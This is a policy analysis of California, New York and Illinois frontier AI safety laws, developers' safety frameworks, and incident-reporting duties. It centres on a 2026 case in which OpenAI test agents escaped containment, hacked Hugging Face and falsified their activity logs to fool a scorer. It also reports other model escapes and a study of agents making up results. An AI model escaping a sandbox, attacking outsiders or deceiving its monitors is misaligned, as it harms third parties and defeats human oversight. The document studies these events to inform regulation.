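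| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of main duties | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 90 days after signature | January 2027 | January 2028 for framework and audit |
| Source | California Legislature | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | AGORA | New York State Senate | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly; Daily Herald |

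### The case for the lighter versions

Scientific uncertainty is probably the best of the serious reasons people had for preferring the lighter bills. To decide whether a risk is "unreasonable", a court or regulator would have to measure it, which nobody can yet do reliably. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after the veto, advised legislators to consider the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. It recommended transparency and incident reporting partly to collect evidence about that risk.

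But the same report gives little support for dropping audits. In passages quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it calls third-party risk assessment "essential" and argues that developers alone can't fully understand their technology's risks. Some commenters on its draft warned that the field was immature and lacked standards. That is a stronger objection to auditing whether a model is safe than to the audit in SB 53's July draft, which would have checked whether a company had done what its protocol said. An auditor who can't determine how dangerous a model is can still, with technical help, find out whether the company ran the tests it promised.

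The cost to smaller firms is a weaker argument against these bills. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Most start-ups would have been far below both thresholds. They might still have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped releasing models that anyone can download and adapt.

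SB 1047 was severe enough on open models that it could have discouraged companies from releasing them. Its release ban covered harm from derivatives as well as from the original model, and the safety protocol had to address what other people might do to the model after training. A company that offers a model only through its own service can add a filter or withdraw access when it finds a problem, but one that has published the weights can do neither. It would have had to predict before release how strangers might modify the model, and might reasonably have decided not to publish. Whether that would have been a loss depends on how dangerous open models are, and the evidence on that is missing.

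Other opponents wanted Congress to act instead. Representative Ro Khanna, a signatory of the 2024 letter, told Mission Local that he didn't regret signing and that regulation works better at the federal level. Companies would find one definition of unreasonable risk easier to follow than fifty. The three state laws now use nearly the same terms, which partly meets this concern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national compliance standard, and OpenAI has described the approach as "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But the common standard contains almost none of the provisions that SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have imposed.

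### Whether bills pass because they are weak

A critic could take this history as evidence that frontier AI bills become law only after losing the provisions that would constrain anyone. California and New York fit that pattern well. In California, Newsom vetoed a bill with a release ban and later signed one without it. In New York, Hochul signed a bill on terms that removed its release ban.

In both states, however, the legislature had passed the strong version, and the governor was the obstacle. The cases are therefore better evidence about two governors, each with a large technology or financial industry in the state, than about what legislators will vote for. Illinois doesn't fit the rule well. Its audit could affect a developer, and the industry coalition TechNet objected to it, but the bill still passed the House with no votes against. The audit is arguably mild, though, and starts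 only in 2028, and no state has yet enacted a release ban. The evidence fits a narrower rule that governors have so far refused direct limits on release but will accept a check on whether a company keeps its own promises.

Even that rests on only four bills, and they are not independent, because New York and Illinois copied California's structure and the same companies lobbied in more than one state. Circumstances also changed between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and two years later endorsed SB 315, though both bills required audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI's statement calling SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". OpenAI may have changed its mind about the risks, or it may have found an audit of its own framework much easier to accept than liability for a catastrophe.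 Separating these explanations would require comparing many more bills, including weak ones that failed.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the 2026 intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had escaped containment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. Wiener, then running for Congress, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, a claim that can be checked against the bill's definitions.

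SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cloud computing cost of more than $100 million. The two thresholds are close together. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. If computing became cheaper, a model just over the first threshold could fall below the second. Outsiders can't be certain without OpenAI's training figures, but a leading developer's strongest models in 2026 would very probably have exceeded both.

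The California Legislature exempted training and evaluation from the bill's ban on risky use, but not from its requirement to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The reporting requirement therefore doesn't depend on whether the agents were taking part in a test.

It is less clear whether the intrusion was a "safety incident". It fits two of the four kinds of event in the definition: a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. But the definition also requires that the event "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Wiener's side could argue that a group of agents able to leave a test environment and attack an outside company had plainly raised the risk of a much larger attack. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the intrusion revealed an existing risk without increasing it, and that it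 caused nothing close to mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Wiener's argument is stronger, since the definition requires only a higher risk and not the harm itself, but a court might have disagreed.

Two other abandoned texts would have made the case easier. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate passed required only that an incident provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", which an event can do by revealing an existing danger. If Hochul had signed that version unchanged, it would have been in force since March 2026, though only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SB 53's July 2025 draft covered any model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke deception. The agents falsified parts of their own activity logs during a test of cybersecurity skills,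 so OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident. The signed law also requires the deception to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. California could therefore have covered this incident without SB 1047 by keeping the draft wording of SB 53, the bill that replaced it.

Even a law that covered the incident might not have prevented it. SB 1047's duties to take reasonable care and to secure the model would have applied to an internal evaluation, although its release ban would not. A developer that expected to pay 10 percent of its training costs might have built stronger containment. But to collect that penalty, the Attorney General would have had to prove that OpenAI violated the law and that the violation caused damage, theft, or an imminent threat to public safety.

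Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, considers the audits more important and thinks they could have helped prevent such incidents. The audits would have started two years earlier than those in Illinois. But developers would have had until the end of 2026 to complete the first audit, and the state's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027, so an auditor might not have examined OpenAI's containment before the agents escaped.

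## What California's SB 53 requires and who writes the rules

As signed, SB 53 puts most of its duties in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send the state government summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The developer decides what to commit to in the framework and can change those commitments later.

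### Coverage and catastrophic risk

Section 22757.11 of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The compute threshold applies as soon as a company starts training a model it intends to use that much compute on.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers only the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage, so ten unconnected cyberattacks that each cost $200 million would not qualify. It excludes risk from information that people can find in much the same form outside AI models, and risk from lawful activity of the federal government. Under section 22757.16, a fall in the value of shares isn't property damage.

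### Ten topics and no standard

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices
2. defining the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
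4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight

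SB 53 sets no limit on risk and doesn't require developers to run any test or install any safeguard. For example, a developer has to explain how it uses third parties, but it doesn't have to use any.

The Attorney General would have some grounds to challenge an almost empty framework, so critics who infer that a company could publish one slightly overstate the law's weakness. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and courts must read the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The Attorney General could argue that a page dismissing catastrophic risk as unimportant isn't a framework because it contains no protocols. This argument would help only in extreme cases, since weak protocols still count as protocols.

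No other body in California can set the missing standards without new legislation. The Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations only to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. The act also overrides any recent city or county rule on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The legislature apparently knew it was leaving out a duty to take due care, because it wrote in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

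The duty to comply is firmer, because a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. If a company promises that two outside teams will test every new model before release, it breaks the law by releasing a model that only one team has tested. If it had promised outside testing "where appropriate", the Attorney General would struggle to prove a breach. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

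### Reports at release and summaries of internal use

Under section 22757.12(c), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, a way to contact the company, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The report satisfies this duty however high the risk it reveals. Because the developer can wait until launch to publish it, outsiders may have no time to object before the model is deployed.

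To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's staff use needs no public report. Section 22757.12(d) partly fills this gap by requiring a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The subsection doesn't require an assessment, so how often and how thoroughly the developer assesses this risk depends on its framework.

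These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Anthropic voluntarily publishes comparable material, with redactions, in its Risk Reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, finds that these reports appear broadly consistent with what SB 53 calls for in the quarterly summaries. A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

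### One topic in two companies' documents

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the fifth topic, the use of third parties, in much more detail than OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's declared framework under SB 53 and also serves as a public summary for the EU code of practice.

| Question | OpenAI, section 5 | Anthropic, section 3.6 |
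|---|---|---|
| When do outsiders take part? | OpenAI "may solicit" their input | Always, if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted |
| Who qualifies? | Experts in relevant domains and other stakeholders | People with experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff |
| What do they see? | Not specified | The report, with only legally necessary redactions |
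| What is the timetable? | None | Anthropic sends the report within a week of giving it to its board and asks for comments within 30 days |
| Is the review public? | Not specified | Yes |
| Is this the company's declared SB 53 framework? | Yes | No |

Under this passage, OpenAI could go a year without consulting anyone, although it may well do more than it promises. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic kept most of its promises, but the mandatory review will rarely apply, because a model is "highly capable" only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's own leadership also decides whether a report is significantly redacted. Williams and Freund conclude that, in the meantime, the company will effectively be assessing itself.

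The last row of the table matters most. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI (2026) also separates its legal framework from its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices the law doesn't require. Both companies have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. For instance, Anthropic's policy doesn't use the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

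Even so, this arrangement lets a company keep its more demanding promises in a voluntary policy, outside the framework it can be penalized for violating. The Attorney General could argue that the voluntary policy also meets the statute's definition of a framework, whatever the company calls it, and a court would have to decide. The statute's ban on false statements about risk management might also apply to the voluntary policy.

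OpenAI makes one strong promise in its legal framework, which is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further mitigations have sufficiently reduced that risk. SB 53 doesn't require any developer to promise this, but it makes the promise enforceable once the developer has written it down. The promise is weaker because OpenAI also decides what is acceptable, and it describes its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment".

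### How a developer changes its framework

Section 22757.12(b) requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, even if it weakens the framework and the only justification is that competitors do less.

The 30 days run from the modification, so a company could apply a weaker rule for weeks before the public learned of it. A revision probably wouldn't excuse an earlier breach, because the old version was the company's framework at the time.

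OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, and material ones go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI then publishes the changes within 30 days, the longest the law allows. Anthropic has a stricter rule for its voluntary policy. Its board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and the company publishes each new version by the day it takes effect.

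### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic had described version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 drops that commitment. Anthropic now recommends measures for the whole industry to keep risks low, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

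The practical effect is clearest for security and automated AI research. The old policy committed Anthropic to protecting the weights of more capable future models against theft by state-level attackers. Version 3.0 includes that standard only in its recommendations for the industry. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the old policy also required the company to write an "affirmative case" arguing that it had mitigated the risks. Version 3.0 removes both the threshold and the requirement, and keeps only a higher threshold, the two-years-in-one test for "highly capable" models.

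Anthropic was close to crossing its old research threshold when it removed the threshold. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. It removed the threshold two weeks later. The company looks to have moved the limit just as it was about to matter, though it wasn't simply trying to avoid paperwork, since it had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that the old threshold did not yet require.

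Anthropic's main justification was that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Anthropic still commits to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors or if they all have strong safety measures. It also kept its existing safeguards and added the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments".

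Observers disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They were also critical at first, but came to think that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have followed.

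Anthropic has since amended the policy four more times, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. The April amendments allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, weakened an internal check. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read the unredacted Risk Reports, so they could object if the public version left out too much. Now Anthropic must show the full text to at least 200 employees and may give the others a minimally redacted version.

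SB 53 did not prevent any of this. Anthropic reads the law as not applying to its voluntary policy. If it did apply, the company would still have met the requirements for the February revision, because it published the new text and its reasons on the same day. Before the law took effect, Anthropic praised it for ensuring that developers could not abandon such commitments "quietly", but the law allows developers to abandon them openly, as Anthropic did with this one.

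### OpenAI's rewriting of its safety rules

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its voluntary safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said this was because models were approaching or reaching the policy's "critical" thresholds. OpenAI had just concluded that its next model, Astra, might have done so in cybersecurity, and had recently disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

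The company changed its practices before it finished the new text. It introduced safeguards at earlier stages and strengthened monitoring throughout development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the stronger monitoring required about 20 percent more computing. The company had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold.

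On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold under the existing policy. With suitable tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. At the end of the month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to codify such practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further safeguards from training to deployment.

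The August changes made OpenAI's practices stricter, but little of that strictness comes from the document that SB 53 enforces, the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework's top cybersecurity tier describes nearly the same ability as the threshold that Astra met, but OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations for that tier, without specifying any safeguard. Unless OpenAI writes the new safeguards into the framework, SB 53's duty to follow it will not stop the company from dropping them.

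### How far a self-written rule can bind

Ziosi and her co-authors defend SB 53's design by arguing that companies know more than regulators, and the history of Anthropic's policy supports their argument. The first version, from 2023, included specific testing figures, such as a sixfold safety buffer below each danger threshold. Anthropic dropped the buffer a year later because the science of testing could not support such precise numbers. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the short interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In 2026 it revised its threshold for automated AI research three times, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A statute that copied the 2023 figures would have kept requiring tests that Anthropic soon considered poor.

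But this is an argument against putting specific tests into law. Legislators could still have required reasonable care and left the choice of tests to the companies, as SB 1047 would have done.

Defenders can also argue that a written promise constrains a developer more than no promise, and over short periods they are right. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday that a model it plans to release on Friday doesn't meet its framework. Before SB 53, it could have released the model anyway and risked only its reputation. Now it must delay the release, change the framework first or break the law. To change the framework, senior people must make a decision and the developer must explain the change publicly. These requirements may prevent a careless release, but they will not prevent a deliberate one, because the developer can publish its explanation weeks after the launch.

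The duty to explain also makes changes easier to notice. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The company's web page of past versions did not highlight the change, though a linked document discussed it. A developer that made a material change of this kind to its SB 53 framework today would have to publish the new text conspicuously and justify the change. This requirement probably matters most for companies that publish less than Anthropic.

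SB 53 lets developers rewrite their own rules, which invites the objection that the rules don't bind them. The objection is strongest when a developer decides that a promise has become too burdensome to keep, because SB 53 then requires only an explanation. A commitment to pause is most valuable when competitors are racing ahead, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment in anticipation of that situation.

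Even without technical expertise, legislators could have made it harder for companies to weaken their frameworks. They could have required a company to publish a weaker framework 90 days before using it, or to keep applying the old version to models already in training. Regulators' lack of knowledge is a good reason for letting companies write their own frameworks, but not for letting them weaken those frameworks with immediate effect.

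## Incident reporting and the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, but the legislature decided which incidents they must report. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent threat, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The first big test of this duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

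### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. The test used agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own with software tools. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents.

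The agents began to reach the internet on 8 July. They were looking for information to help them cheat on the test, and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the company's production systems. According to a technical report by OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. OpenAI's customers were unaffected, and there are no reports of anyone being hurt.

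*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

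Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. It did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and they connected them to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July. If SB 53 had applied and its 15-day reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report. That report would have gone to the state in confidence, so the public learned more from the voluntary disclosure than it would have from one made under the law.

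### The four kinds of critical safety incident

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Further condition | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Causes death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Far below either figure |
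| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Causes death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

"Loss of control", in its ordinary sense, describes the event well. But break-ins to a software company's servers almost never injure anyone, so the injury condition excludes most cyber incidents other than attacks on places like hospitals or water plants.

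The remaining category is deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined it in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found every element uncertain. Some of the evidence that has appeared since then strengthens the case that OpenAI should have reported.

In July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had hidden anything. Wijk and colleagues later found falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, though the cases they spotted were all small trials. Whenever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI's possible defense, that cheating on a test is different from subverting a company's monitoring, looks weak because the agents believed the scorer would read the records to check their behavior, and the false entries ended up in OpenAI's real files.

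The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and ExploitGym tests hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is sensible, because researchers often build tests to elicit deception and nobody needs a report each time one succeeds. OpenAI could still argue that it applies here, because a hacking test with the safeguards off invites a model to get around controls. Developers can make similar arguments about many tests, and they first run their most dangerous models in tests.

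Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion did little financial damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential for harm. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both on a smaller scale. OpenAI's technical report describes the abilities they showed as "a critical shift in the security landscape", and one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". The law also requires only that an incident *demonstrate* a higher risk, not that it cause one.

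A court could therefore find that the intrusion was reportable, but a company with 15 days to decide would have a strong incentive to resolve three doubtful points in its own favour. Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 makes reporting depend on whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous, which the state needs a report to find out.

### The hearing of 10 August

Two committees of the California State Assembly held a joint hearing on frontier AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Their background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion of damage. The summary leaves out deception, the one category that might have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion.

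Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services, acknowledged that the state knew about the recent incidents only because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the office's reporting portal had received any reports. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow did not mention any, replying that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI had not met the threshold.

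Bauer-Kahan had already said that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily check, because although anyone can look up whether a company has published a framework, incident reports go to the state confidentially. The portal would be empty whether every developer was obeying the law and had nothing to report or all of them were ignoring it.

She also said, correctly, that the law left "gaping holes", but she misdescribed one of them. She said a loss of control counted only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Under the law, one injured person is enough, but the injury must actually have happened.

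Snow promised to keep evaluating the thresholds. His office had briefed developers on their reporting duties after the incidents, and it was still writing procedures for extreme cases more than seven months after the law took effect. In September, after the evidence of falsified records had come out, the office defended the threshold again, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but few cybersecurity incidents involve hundreds of agents attacking a third party without their developer's knowledge. By late October, lawmakers were calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

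### Other incidents outside the law

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It announced on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threats policy at Anthropic, told the committees that Claude had not broken out of a test environment. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet, while Claude's instructions said it had no connection. The real organisations had names very similar to those of the examples in the test.

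These cases would fall outside even a generous reading of the deception category, because human error gave the models internet access and they had no need to deceive anyone. One of the models was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not have required a report about it however much harm it had done. Guru suggested that legislators might need to lower the compute threshold.

Meta also disclosed that its AI had entered outside production systems. A day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it reported that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED. In early September, Reuters tied OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents.

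The German case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on voluntary disclosure, because the public learned of it from journalists about four months later. OpenAI's openness about the Hugging Face intrusion is also weaker evidence for voluntary disclosure than it seems, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar incidents they have not disclosed.

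### What the outside investigators could examine

Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk and colleagues. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations. They took no payment from OpenAI and spent six days at its offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, let them question its researchers and supplied the computing for their analysis. Few outsiders have had this much access to a developer's records.

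They agreed to limit themselves to seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise had gone, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. They covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded warning signs in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text. The investigators say they noted any redaction that mattered to their conclusions, including one about how OpenAI had trained and used the experimental model.

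Because there was so much data, Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but said little about OpenAI's organisational failures, including what the company knew and when. OpenAI's technical report covers some of this. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. They shut it down and made some fixes. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day.

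This account is candid, but it comes from the company itself. Only someone who can demand documents could check it, such as the Attorney General, who has announced an investigation. An incident report under SB 53 would not have been enough to check it either, since the report has to contain little more than a date and a short description. Bauer-Kahan thought the state had probably learned more from the companies' voluntary statements than it would have from SB 53.

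### The case for a narrow threshold

California could easily receive more reports than it can use. In May 2026, METR published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped test environments, and others made up results. Cheating on tests is even more common, and if developers had to report every instance, officials might overlook important reports. Ziosi and her co-authors say California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage incident information, but they also want the state to ensure that it learns enough about serious incidents.

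Confidentiality is also a concern. A report on an event like this one may reveal trade secrets and unfixed flaws in widely used software. A state office that collected such reports would be an attractive target for hackers.

A broad reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents by going back through its records, and it might have searched less eagerly if each discovery had brought legal risk. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar effect when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment that the company can skip or do badly.

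The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced on 23 July, makes a similar distinction. The bill would require reports if a model hid its actions from monitoring or its developer lost control of it, even if nobody was hurt. But it exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so it probably would not have required a report of the attack that its sponsors cited as a reason for the bill.

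All these concerns are good reasons to keep reports short, selective and confidential, but not for the state to wait until a loss of control has injured someone, since the police and the press would probably know about it by then anyway.

### Near misses

Aviation has dealt with the same problem through two reporting channels. In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify federal accident investigators of certain dangerous events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report lesser mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported to the programme in time. Near misses often have the same causes as crashes and are much more common, so investigators can learn from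 them before a fatal crash happens.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess who had filed an anonymous report. Models also change within months, so lessons from one may not apply to the next. But mandatory reporting carries over fairly well, because a model that escapes its test environment is more like a flight control failure than a pilot's minor mistake.

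A duty to report near misses might have warned the state before the attack. If OpenAI had been required to report the events of late May within 15 days, the state would have heard by about 10 June, four weeks before the agents reached the internet on 8 July. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, or on 30 June under the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois have chosen.

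California could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, so a report might have changed nothing. However, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write it and probably get a senior colleague's approval. The company admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. Preparing a report in June might have helped them realise this sooner.

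### A definition that would cover the intrusion

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failure of safeguards. This is the right aim, but it would be hard to enforce as a statutory test because each company would have to judge what other people would find surprising. A definition based on observable events would leave less room for argument. It could cover any case in which a developer's AI system

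- gains access to someone else's computer systems without their permission, or
- gets past a barrier that the developer set up to contain or monitor it.

Neither part requires an injury or proof of deception. The definition would have to include unreleased models and models in training or testing. It could exempt only behaviour that a test was designed to produce and that stayed inside the test environment. It would also have to cover every model that a large developer runs, regardless of training compute, or it would miss one of the models in Anthropic's incidents.

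The first part would cover the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three cases and probably the German website. The second would cover the model that posted to GitHub and the events at OpenAI in May and June. It would also cover many minor escapes, so legislators could let companies report those in a periodic summary and keep the short deadline for events that affect outsiders.

The deadline should run from when security or testing staff recognise the event. If it ran from when senior leaders understood it, OpenAI's duty to report the May events might not have begun until after the attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a brief notice first and a full report once it has dealt with the emergency. They also want officials to have the power to investigate. Without that power, the state would still depend on what the company chose to include.

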